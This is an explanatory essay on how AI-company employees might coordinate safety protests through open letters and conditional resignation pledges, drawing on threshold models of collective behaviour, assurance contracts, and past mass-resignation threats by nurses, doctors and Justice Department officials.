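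The signers praised OpenAI's safety work in their letter, but they also demanded the return of Altman, whom Sutskever had accused of making safe development harder. Nadella, explaining his choice of new directors, said that he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024, the company told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She could have looked for another job within OpenAI but saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left.

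## Why do such threats spread within days or not at all?

OpenAI's letter spread through almost the entire company in a day, whereas the two colleagues who publicly backed Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic stayed in their jobs. Most people look at what their colleagues are doing before they commit themselves, so two workforces can behave very differently even if their opinions are almost identical. The contrast therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's staff cared more, though they may have.

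### Who will go second?

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a group a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, but he also had strikes in mind, because being one of only a few strikers is risky.

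Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

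The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% have joined today, tomorrow's share is the fraction of people whose thresholds are 60% or less. The cascade stops when tomorrow's share equals today's, because nobody still waiting has seen enough people join.

Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 out of 100, and changed only the standard deviation, or how widely the thresholds spread around that average. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of participants rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just beyond that point. Applying his rule to standard deviations of 12 and 13 gives the following numbers of participants.

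| Round | Standard deviation 12 | Standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

On average, people in the two groups are equally willing to sign. But the group with the wider spread has a few more people who will sign when few others have, and they are enough to keep the numbers rising. It still takes eight rounds to reach 16 people, then only three more to reach 94. If each round took a day, someone who checked after a week would probably expect the letter to fail.

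Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. Someone organising a staff letter may therefore achieve more by finding one person who is prepared to sign second than by making every employee slightly more worried. But once the spread of thresholds is wide enough for participation to jump, widening it further slowly lowers the final number of participants, because more people have thresholds that no turnout could meet.

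### Hidden opinions

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. A government can therefore look secure until a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger, and then its support may collapse. The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part, because each had known only their own opinion. Afterwards, such a revolution looks inevitable because so many people have revealed grievances they used to hide.

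Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees privately want to pause a training run, but only 20 say so. A newcomer would guess that 2% of the staff are concerned. If the company then fires one of the 20 and 30 more people speak up in protest, their example may lead another hundred to do the same. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike hiding their preferences, and that how hard they find it depends on the person and the situation. An engineer who believes that her work endangers people presumably finds silence harder than a colleague with mild doubts, so she should need fewer others to speak up before she does.

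This theory is hard to test because a silent workforce could be full of hidden concern or have none, and telling the difference requires measuring private opinion. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, did this with students in Hong Kong, using a list experiment. Respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and researchers estimate support for a sensitive statement by comparing answers to lists with and without it. When asked directly, 22% of the students supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, but the list estimate was about 39%. For Hong Kong's independence, which 47% supported openly, the two methods' estimates did not differ significantly. The students were therefore hiding some controversial opinions and not others, and it would have been hard to guess which. Before asking anyone to sign a letter,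 staff at an AI company could use the same method to estimate how many colleagues want a pause.

Silence can hide support for a threat, but people can also sign without supporting it, as some of OpenAI's signers may have done under pressure. A long list of signatures can therefore overstate support. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it, but went along because they would have lost status by refusing.

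### Knowing that others know

Even people who know that their friends agree with them may fail to act. The political scientist Michael Chwe studied groups in which each person has a threshold, the total number of people who must take part before she will join, and people learn one another's thresholds through their social ties. In one of his examples, explained in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, each of four people will act only if at least three of them do, including herself, and each knows only the thresholds of the people she has ties with.

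In the first arrangement, the four form a square, and each has ties with two neighbours. Everyone knows of three willing people, counting herself, yet nobody acts. Person 1 knows that person 2 is willing but doesn't know whether person 3, on the opposite corner, is willing too. If person 3 weren't, person 2 would know of only two willing people and would stay out. Person 1 can't rely on person 2, or on person 4 for the same reason, so she stays out too.

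If three of them instead form a triangle and the fourth is tied to only one of the three, there are still four ties. But everyone in the triangle now knows that the others are willing and that the others know it too. Because they have this common knowledge, the three act, while the fourth does not.

Common knowledge is hard to create through private messages. If one engineer writes to another that she will sign, she needs a reply to know that he read it, he needs to know that his reply arrived, and so on. A meeting solves this because everyone there can see the others hearing the same news. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to contribute to a shared benefit when the contribution threshold was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately. They were also more certain about how many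 others would contribute.

Chwe concluded that cascade models make collective action look more fragile than it is. Granovetter's stalled riot shows why this might be true. One person is rioting, and two more will each join once they see two others rioting. If those two talk and agree to join together, each will see two others rioting, and the remaining 97 will follow.

### Counts, anonymity and senior names

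A live signature count shows staff how many colleagues have joined, and if everyone can see it, the number becomes common knowledge. This helps a letter that is doing well, but a count stuck at 12 out of 2,000 shows undecided staff that hardly anyone is joining. Organisers who expect a slow start might do better to collect the first hundred names privately and publish them together.

Anonymous signing protects signers from retaliation, so it should attract people who would otherwise sign only after many others had, and reveal opinions they normally hide. However, management may doubt that the signers are real, and colleagues can't see whether anyone they trust has signed. Anonymous signers can also stay in their jobs without losing face. Anonymity is therefore more useful for measuring opinion than for threatening to leave.

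A senior employee's signature may influence colleagues more than other signatures do. Granovetter gives the example of a person in a crowd of 100 who will join only if at least 50% have joined. With 48 in, she would normally stay out, but 15 of her 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and each friend influences her as much as two strangers. Weighted this way, the count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins. A respected research director could have the same effect on an entire department, and her signature also suggests that the company will find it awkward to punish the others. At OpenAI, the chief technology officer reportedly signed first. But this won't work everywhere, because the influence of elites depends on the structure of the network and on people's own motives, as Siegel found in *Social Networks and Collective Action*.

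### Do people behave this way?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. They earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

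In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but the 25% figure may not apply to a staff revolt. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be universal, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Their participants had no stake in either name and earned money only by matching their partner. An employee who thinks a training run is safe gains nothing from matching a colleague who resigns over it. The confederates also never wavered. At a company the size of OpenAI in 2023, the equivalent would have been about 190 people determined to act whatever anyone else did.

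The Hong Kong study tested the cascade model more directly by changing people's beliefs about turnout and recording whether they then took part. A week before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of the other study participants they thought would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students that 17% of study participants planned to attend. Two weeks later, 1,234 students reported whether they had marched.

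After receiving the figure, students who had guessed too low expected turnout among their peers to be about 4.5 percentage points higher than similar students who had not received it, and they became 2.1 points less likely to march. Students who had guessed too high lowered their expectations by about 9.5 points and became 6.4 points more likely to march.

A cascade needs the opposite reaction, and Granovetter's rule assumes that extra participants never put anyone off. If employees reacted as these students did, each rise in a live count of signatures would persuade some of them to leave signing to others, and the letter could stall well short of a majority. The researchers suggest that some students may have felt less needed at a large march, while others may have expected the police to crack down on a big crowd or wanted to prove their commitment by turning up when few others did. Granovetter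 considered a similar case, in which cautious people join a riot at 50% participation but leave at 90% because they fear reprisals. Participation might then rise and fall without ever settling.

The result deserves some caution because only 37 students marched, going by the published percentages. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who received it marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not. The second comparison matters more for cascades, but it is weak by the usual statistical standard. Cantoni and colleagues think one-off protests, which either succeed or collapse, are more likely to follow the cascade pattern than marches in a long-running movement.

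OpenAI's revolt was a single event, and its staff had only days to reverse the decision. A safety campaign that produces a series of open letters, as in 2026, is more like the Hong Kong marches. Its organisers have more reason to worry that a long list of signatures will make other people think theirs aren't needed.

### When joining can cost a job

An employee who signs a letter is safer if 500 others have signed, because the company can't easily fire them all, just as a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a bigger crowd. But if she resigns, she forfeits the same unvested shares whether she leaves alone or with 500 colleagues.

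Employees therefore have one threshold for signing and another, usually much higher, for resigning. An employee might sign once 50 colleagues have, but leave only if a rival company has offered her a job. A workforce full of such people could produce hundreds of signatures in an afternoon and hardly any resignations. The Hong Kong students show how large the gap between intention and action can be. About 17% planned to march or thought they probably would, but only 3% went. One possible reason is that organisers expected the march to be led by a bookseller whom mainland Chinese authorities had arrested, and he pulled out that morning because he feared for his safety. A staff letter that relies heavily on one famous signer could similarly lose support if she makes her own deal with management.

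Thresholds also depend on job security. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. A researcher at an AI company whom three competitors are trying to hire is in much the same position as a tenured teacher.

### When staff sit in separate teams

Splitting a company into teams that rarely talk can stop a cascade even if the workforce as a whole has the right mix of thresholds. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, as in the riot example, and each team is a random sample of 100 people. A team has a 37% chance of having nobody willing to start, and a further 14% chance of having one starter and nobody willing to go second. About half the teams will therefore produce at most one protester.

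Friendships can also keep a threat from spreading. Granovetter's colleague simulated a crowd with evenly spread thresholds for joining a riot, in which friends counted for more than strangers. The most common result in most versions was a single rioter. People who would have joined if they had weighed everyone equally held back because their friends had not joined. Siegel likewise found that extra social ties can reduce participation in some settings.

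Whether a threat spreads also depends on where the most worried people work. Chwe found that spreading out people who are strongly inclined to act can help a group, but spreading them too thinly can hurt it. If a company's most worried researchers are all in one safety team, they can easily agree among themselves but have little influence on the engineers who run the training. If each team has only one, none of them has a close colleague to count on. Two or three per team may work better, although neither model gives an exact number for a real company.

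### When the most concerned have already left

In the table's wider group, about three of the 100 people will act without waiting for anyone. If those three stay and sign a letter, the other 97 will eventually follow. But if they resign separately before the dispute begins, nobody is left to start, and the final number of participants is zero, even though the other 97 are as concerned as before.

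A resignation might still count towards colleagues' thresholds if they treat it as the first act of a protest. This is more likely if the person who leaves makes a demand that others can take up. The thresholds of those who remain can also change. Granovetter stressed that a threshold belongs to a particular situation, so a frightening test result or the firing of a popular colleague could lead someone who has never complained to start a protest.

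### Measuring thresholds in advance

The model would be most useful if organisers, or managers, could measure thresholds before a dispute. Granovetter admitted that this is difficult, and suggested inferring them afterwards from the order in which people joined. But a high threshold can't explain why someone joined late if her joining late is the only evidence for it. The order can also depend on when people wake up. Most of OpenAI's staff had signed their letter by 8:45 a.m. in San Francisco, and an employee who signed an hour later may have been asleep rather than waiting for hundreds of colleagues to sign first.

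Granovetter describes one attempt at real prediction, a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier that used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated how women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 of the villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance, so this was only partly a forecast.

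Researchers also study a biased sample of cases. Cantoni and colleagues point out that scholars usually examine protest movements after they have become large and successful. The same is probably true of staff revolts, since a letter that stalls at a dozen signatures may never become public.

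## How would a conditional pledge to quit work?

The first employee to resign in protest can't know whether anyone will follow. A conditional pledge removes that uncertainty by binding nobody until enough people have signed. If the pledge requires 200 signatures and only 150 people sign, none of them has to resign. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding websites use the same idea when they refund backers of a project that misses its funding target.

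### What a minimum can and can't fix

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) describes a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps to build it gains 900 if her neighbours help too, but loses 100 if they don't, because a half-built dike is useless. If she stays at home while they build it, she gains 950. So she may stay at home because she fears wasting her effort, or because she hopes to benefit from other people's. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people have come forward, she no longer has to fear wasting her effort. She is still tempted to free-ride, unless the dike needs everyone in town.

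A conditional pledge to quit gives researchers a reason to let others sign. If it takes effect only when at least 200 of 1,000 researchers sign, no signer has to worry about leaving alone, but each would prefer to be one of the 800 who keep their shares and still get the change of policy. Requiring all 1,000 to sign would remove that option, but a single refusal would then defeat the pledge. The pledge can also fail because researchers expect it to. If signing takes any trouble, those who expect it to fail won't bother.

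Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays everyone who signed if the contract fails. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes his simplest case. Ten people would each get $100 of benefit from something that costs $800, so each could pay $80 and be $20 better off. Suppose all ten have to sign, and the organiser promises each signer $5 if anyone refuses. A person who refuses gains nothing. If she signs, she gains $20 if the other nine also sign and $5 if any of them refuses. Signing is therefore better whatever she expects the others to do, which economists call a dominant strategy. Everyone signs, and the organiser pays no bonus.

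The argument is weaker when the contract needs only some of the group to sign, because a person who expects enough others to sign would rather stay out. The argument also assumes that everyone knows how much the others want the result. Tabarrok relaxes this assumption and finds that the chance of success depends heavily on how widely people's valuations vary. If valuations are spread evenly from zero upwards in a large group, the organiser does best by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time. In an example with 100 people whose valuations are close together, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that the method can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some floor. Staff at AI companies disagree widely about the danger, so their valuations are probably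 spread out too.

Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that the bonuses worked in laboratory experiments that Tabarrok ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But a promise to pay money is much easier to enforce than a promise to resign, and Tabarrok's model assumes enforcement. A researcher could sign, collect $10,000 from a sponsor if the pledge failed, and keep her job if it succeeded. The bonus would then produce signatures but no resignations. A deposit that she loses by staying would better test whether she intends to quit, although fewer people would sign.

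### Two proposals

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a work stoppage that would start only once at least N employees at every frontier AI company had signed a pledge. Before collecting pledges, the organisers would survey staff on whether they would accept some version of the plan and, if not, why. The survey would cover the sensitive beliefs of identifiable people, so it would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university.

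If the survey found enough interest, the organisers would build a secure website where staff signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would keep the names confidential until every company reached the minimum. Until then, it would publish a running total for each company without identifying it (for example, "Org. A: 27"), so that signers could see the stoppage coming and prepare.

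The proposal's provisional list has seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Any of them could block the whole pledge by failing to reach its minimum. If each had an independent 90% chance of reaching it, the chance that all seven would is only 48%, and at 80% each it is 21%. The minimum may be hardest to reach at the Chinese companies, because their researchers could face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. But any company left out could carry on while the others stopped. In May, a commenter on the proposal estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need staff at xAI to take part.

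This pledge has no red line, so nobody can dispute whether the company crossed one, but the company also can't prevent the stoppage by behaving well. The aim is to slow research for a while and push governments to act, partly following the example of the biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life. According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. But companies could just as easily cite the missing signatures as proof that their staff aren't worried.

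Another proposal, which grew out of the question of whether AI safety staff should unionise, is meant to deter companies. Employees would agree to resign if their employer crossed certain red lines, and would make the agreement public. They would all sign the same text, because management can't easily take account of hundreds of slightly different personal red lines. A third party would hold the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed.

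A researcher might join a company because of its safety commitments and tell her new boss that she will quit if it abandons them. If it does, she is unlikely to reverse the decision on her own, and if she stays, her next threat will be less convincing. Under a joint resignation agreement, the company would know before it broke the commitment that it might lose 200 people. If that deterred the company, none of them would have to leave.

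### What should count as crossing the line?

One possible red line is training a model above a certain size without an outside safety review. Management could get around this by staying just below the size limit, splitting the training into two runs, or hiring an undemanding reviewer. According to the resignation proposal, an employer's best response would be to look for exceptions that let it keep improving its models without technically crossing the line.

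A broad red line, such as "developing AI recklessly", has fewer loopholes but invites more argument about whether the company has crossed it. Signers would also stand to lose millions of dollars by quitting, which would give them a reason to decide that the company had behaved acceptably. A specific test with a statement of its purpose might work better. For example, the company would cross the line if it trained a larger model without review, or restructured the work to avoid review.

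Somebody has to judge whether the pledge's condition has been met. If the signers vote on it, the decision falls to people who must resign if the answer is yes. An outside panel would have less at stake, but it would need confidential information that the company has strong reasons to withhold. The resignation proposal suggests giving the job to the third party that holds the signers' names, but notes that this may only shift the problem to that party.

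A fixed deadline, like the one Astral Codex Ten proposes for bringing in independent evaluators, reduces the need for judgment. If the agreement requires the evaluators' signed report by 1 March and none appears, the condition for quitting is met, regardless of what happened in a secret training run. The company could still publish a poor report on time, so the agreement would have to name acceptable evaluators and specify the access they need.

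A red line can also be too mild or too severe. Few people will give up millions of dollars in unvested shares because a model behaved alarmingly in one test, and management knows it. But if the line is an AI system that can do most of the company's research, the staff may be replaceable by the time the company crosses it. *AI safety has 12 months left* makes a related argument that safety researchers may stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months as AI takes over more of their work. That forecast may be wrong, but a pledge that requires overwhelming evidence of danger could easily take effect too late.

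Organisers could set a different response for each event. Signers might stop capability work for a month if the company misses the evaluators' deadline, and resign if it then starts the training run anyway. They risk less by stopping work than by resigning, so management has more reason to believe they will do it. The stoppage would also show everyone how many signers keep their word before anybody has to quit.

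### Who gets to see the names?

Signers are most exposed when there are few of them. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) examines the same problem among people who hold damaging information, and the first of them to come forward often suffers most. In an information escrow, a trusted intermediary holds the information and forwards it only if conditions agreed beforehand are met. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could lodge a complaint to be passed on only if at least one other person accuses the same individual. A staff pledge could work the same way, with a threshold of 200 people instead of two.

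The intermediary might still leak the names or lose them to a hacker. Callisto, a US non-profit that helps survivors of sexual assault find out whether someone else has named the same attacker, protects reports with encryption. Its system turns the attacker's identity into a secret straight line and attaches one point on that line to each report. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one report reveals nothing. A second report about the same person supplies another point, which is enough to work out the line and, from it, the key that unlocks the reports.

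The method extends to larger groups because more complicated curves take more points to determine. A polynomial of degree 199 takes 200 points, so nobody could read any of the list until the 200th person signed. Somebody would still have to contact the signers and act on the result.

Encryption does not keep out people who sign in bad faith. If the list unlocked at 200 names and 190 researchers had signed, ten managers could add their names, unlock the list and then stay in their jobs. Checking employment records wouldn't stop them, because they do work at the company. Organisers could require two existing signers to vouch for each new one, but those two would then know that person had signed.

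If nobody checks that the signers work at the company, management could dismiss the total as the work of outsiders. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The company runs the mail server and could look for the confirmation message. Signers could avoid the server by showing a payslip or staff badge on a video call, but they would have to trust whoever inspects it.

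### Changing one's mind, and paying the rent

Because people's circumstances change, signers could withdraw under the May proposal, and would be expected to if they left the company. But if they can withdraw at any time, a pledge with 205 signers and a minimum of 200 lapses when six people drop out the night before the company crosses the line, which is when they will be most tempted to. Requiring 30 days' notice would prevent this, though some people would then refuse to sign.

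Immigration rules make the pledge riskier for some signers than for others. A researcher on an H-1B visa can work in the United States only for a sponsoring employer, and if she loses her job, she has 60 days to find a new sponsor. According to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the country was educated elsewhere, although some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

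The resignation proposal would have non-profits hire signers who might lose their visas, since some non-profit employers are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas. Donors could pay the legal bills. But the jobs would have to involve real work, and a small research institute might have to find enough work for dozens of people in the same week.

Lost pay is easier to replace than lost shares. A fund that gave 200 people $10,000 a month for six months would need $12 million, which a few wealthy donors could provide, while the unvested shares in the earlier example were worth $500 million. A realistic fund would help junior staff with few savings, but it would make little difference to a senior researcher with many unvested shares.

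### Do people keep conditional promises?

The Free State Project offers some evidence of how a conditional pledge works. Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, founded it in 2001 to persuade 20,000 libertarians to move to one small American state, where they might have political influence. The participants later chose New Hampshire. Early (2016) reported in *Free State Project reaches milestone* that signers declared their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the project's reaching 20,000 signers. Reason's *Free State Project Participants* explains that this condition spared them from arriving nearly alone.

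The Free State Project's organisers hoped to find 20,000 people by 2006 but did not reach that number until February 2016. By then, close to 2,000 had moved without waiting for the rest, according to The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016). The others had until February 2021 to move.

Five years after that deadline, the project estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 participants had moved since it began, the Concord Monitor reported in March 2026. Even if all of them were among the original 20,000 signers, only 30% to 50% of the signers kept their word. Excluding the early movers, 22% to 44% of the remaining 18,000 or so did. Both ranges are probably too high, because the total includes people who moved after the deadline, such as a man the newspaper interviewed who arrived in 2025, and presumably others who signed up after 2016. The estimate also comes from the project itself, which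 would like the number to be large.

An earlier promise to move, which didn't depend on how many others signed, seems to have fared little better. Reason's *Free State Update* describes 1,000 people who agreed to move within two years. Around 2009, probably after that deadline, only about 450 participants had moved.

Staff at an AI company might keep such a pledge more often than Free State signers did. Some of those signers waited more than a decade, long enough for their circumstances or views to change, and hardly anyone would have noticed if they didn't move. A pledge among colleagues could take effect within months, and everyone in the office would see who stayed. But quitting could mean giving up millions of dollars, which moving to New Hampshire usually doesn't. The project's record is a good reason not to count every signature as a departure, but it doesn't show what percentage of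 AI researchers who signed would quit.

### Setting the minimum

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and a pledge to quit takes effect only if at least 200 of them sign. Exactly 200 sign, and the company crosses the red line. If 60% of the signers keep their promise, 120 leave, or 12% of the researchers. If 40% do, 80 leave. On the invented cost curve used earlier, it took 81 guaranteed departures to win a $300 million demand, so this pledge would succeed at 60% and narrowly fail at 40%.

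If the organisers want D people to leave and expect a share f of signers to follow through, they need D/f signers. The table applies this to the same company, with a target of 200 departures.

| Signers who follow through | Departures if 200 sign | Signers needed for 200 departures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 223 |
| 60% | 120 | 334 |
| 40% | 80 | 500 |
| 25% | 50 | 800 |

Below 20%, even a pledge signed by every researcher would fall short.

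These are averages, so a careful organiser would add a margin. If each signer had an independent 60% chance of leaving, a minimum of about 360 signers would make at least 200 departures roughly 95% likely. But colleagues watch one another, so they are likely to leave or stay together. If follow-through is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, 360 signers would produce either 288 departures or 144, and the organisers would need 500 signers to be sure of at least 200.

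A higher minimum leaves room for some signers to break their promise, but it is harder to reach. It may also attract people who would never join a smaller group, so there is no obvious number to choose. One solution is to let each signer state her own minimum confidentially. Imagine that 150 researchers would leave in a group of at least 100, another 120 in a group of at least 250, and a further 200 in a group of at least 500. A common minimum of 200 would fail because only the first 150 would accept it, and 500 would fail because only 470 people are willing to leave at all. An intermediary who saw everyone's answers would find that the first two groups total 270, which meets all of their conditions, and could bind those 270 people to the pledge. The intermediary would in effect run the cascade privately, so nobody would have to go first.

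Broken promises can still lead other signers to back out. Someone who agreed to leave with at least 249 others may refuse if only 160 are going, and her refusal gives the next person a reason to stay. The intermediary could guard against this by collecting signed resignation letters once the company had crossed the line, and delivering them only when there were enough to meet every remaining signer's minimum. Anyone who backed out would then do so before her colleagues had given up their jobs. Management would use the delay to make private offers, so the signers would want to keep it to a few days.

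## When have mass resignation threats worked in other professions?

In October 2007, Tehy, a Finnish nurses' union, collected its members' resignations and handed them all in at once. The members got a pay rise without leaving their jobs. Czech hospital doctors and senior officials at the US Justice Department have also won concessions by preparing to leave together. In South Korea, thousands of trainee doctors left, and the government gave way only after more than a year.

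### Nurses and doctors

Tehy wanted a 24% pay rise over 28 months for nurses who worked for local authorities. It asked its members whether they would consider resigning, then on 15 October gave the employers the names of 12,800 people who would leave on 19 November. Eurofound's *Nurses' union rejects pay offer and calls for industrial action* (2007) notes that people who resign have less job security than strikers. Tehy therefore told nurses not to apply for the vacant posts, and insisted that nobody taking part would return until the employers had taken everyone back.

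About 300 people withdrew their names, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle laiksi potilasturvallisuuden varmistamisesta terveydenhuollon työtaistelun aikana* (2007), a bill on patient safety. The rest made up about 22% of the local authorities' 57,500 trained care staff. But in many hospital districts, the share was 40% to 100% in critical units such as intensive care and emergency departments. Hospitals could not train replacements in five weeks, and the government expected patients to die.

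Ministers said they had no extra money for the nurses. On 16 November, parliament passed the bill, which let provincial authorities order nurses who had resigned back to work for up to a week at a time. The government expected to use this power on 10% to 20% of them. Scally's *Finnish nurses threaten all-out strike* reported that union leaders told nurses to switch off their phones and ignore their doorbells to avoid the orders. A court had also ruled that nurses with civil servant status could not take part, so Tehy withdrew about 750 of them.

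The two sides reached a deal late on Sunday 18 November. EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal*, which carries Tehy's own account, gives the rise as 22% to 28% over four years. This was only a partial victory, because the contract ran much longer than the one Tehy had asked for. Spread evenly, the rise comes to between 5.5 and 7 percentage points a year, compared with about 10 in Tehy's demand. The offer Tehy had rejected, which Flak (2007) put at just over 12% for 28 months, came to about 5 points a year.

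The Czech campaign, called "Thank you, we're leaving", took longer to build. In March 2010, the doctors' union asked hospital doctors to be ready to quit by the end of the year and look for work abroad, according to Eurofound's *Hospital doctors’ resignation campaign* (2011). The union wanted doctors' pay to be between 1.5 and 3 times the national average wage. 3,837 doctors gave notice to leave on 1 March 2011. They were about 24% of the 16,000 doctors in state hospitals, the total given in Radio Prague's *President slams doctors over exodus*. One told the BBC, in *Czech doctors go for broke*, that he had enough money for a month or two and was already applying to companies that send doctors to Ireland and the United Kingdom.

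At first the government refused to raise pay. Radio Prague's *Government determined to ride out the storm in the health sector* reported that some officials saw the resignations as a chance to reorganise the hospitals. The health minister, Leoš Heger, later promised two billion crowns (about €80 million) for salaries. The union wanted the promise in writing, and its members would start withdrawing their notices only three days after both sides signed, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Czech health care crisis over, doctors promised EUR80mil*.

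South Korea's trainee doctors gave their government almost no time to respond. On 6 February 2024, the government announced that it would raise annual medical school admissions by 2,000, from 3,058. About 10,000 trainees submitted their resignations on 19 February and left the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Six Months of Conflict Over Medical School Expansion*. They wanted the government to improve their pay and working conditions instead of training more doctors. JURIST's *South Korea will not suspend licences for striking trainee doctors* (2024) puts trainees at 40% of hospital staff, which presumably means 40% of doctors at the large teaching hospitals.

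The government told the trainees to return by 29 February and threatened to suspend their licences, but dropped that threat in July. A year after the walkout, 5,176 of the 9,222 who had resigned or declined posts were working at other medical institutions, according to The Korea Herald's *After resigning en masse last year, many junior doctors now work elsewhere*. These jobs helped the trainees stay out, but may also have made it easier for the government not to give in, since more than half of them were still working in medicine.

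In March 2025, the education ministry agreed to freeze admissions at about 3,000 if all the trainees returned, Reuters reported. By then, parliament had impeached Yoon Suk Yeol, the president who had refused to back down. The education minister still thought medical schools should admit more students, but said restoring trust was also important, according to Times Higher Education's *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike*. The trainees did not start returning until September, 18 months after they had left (The Japan Times' *South Korean doctors end walkout* (2025)).

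### Justice Department officials

The officials who threatened to resign in March 2004 wanted President George W. Bush to change a secret surveillance programme. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of it had no legal basis. On 10 March, two White House officials visited the attorney general, John Ashcroft, in hospital to seek his approval for the programme, but he refused. Bush renewed it the next day without the department's signature.

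James Comey, Ashcroft's deputy, wrote a resignation letter that he intended to submit on Friday 12 March. He later testified that other senior officials were ready to leave too, including the FBI director, Robert Mueller. *As Many as 30 Top DOJ Officials Would Have Resigned* (In These Times) describes them as virtually the department's entire top leadership. Ashcroft's chief of staff begged Comey to wait a few days so that Ashcroft would be well enough to resign with everyone else (WUSF (2007)).

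Nobody had to resign. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush, who overruled his own counsel and told the department to change the programme, according to The Washington Times (2007). On 19 March, Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk (records of who communicates with whom, without the content). But EFF, a digital rights group, describes this as a transition to collecting it under a secret court's order. The officials had forced the president to find a better legal basis for the surveillance, but did not get him to end it.

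In January 2021, Justice Department officials demanded only that the president leave the department's leadership alone. Donald Trump was considering replacing the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark, a lower-ranking official who promised to pursue Trump's false claims of election fraud. During a three-hour meeting on 3 January, Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, and others told Trump that all the department's assistant attorneys general would resign if he replaced Rosen with Clark (WITF's *Senate report details Trump's efforts to use DOJ to overturn election results* (2021)).

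Donoghue also asked Trump what would happen if hundreds of people resigned within 48 hours, and another official said that Clark would be left leading a "graveyard", according to E&E News' *Report details Jeffrey Clark’s last-ditch plea to Trump*. The figure of hundreds was a prediction, because the people in the room could vouch only for themselves and the colleagues they had spoken to. Trump had little time to test it, since Congress was due to certify the election result three days later. Two White House lawyers also threatened to quit, and Lucas (2021) reports that Trump dropped the idea of putting Clark in charge only at the end of the meeting.

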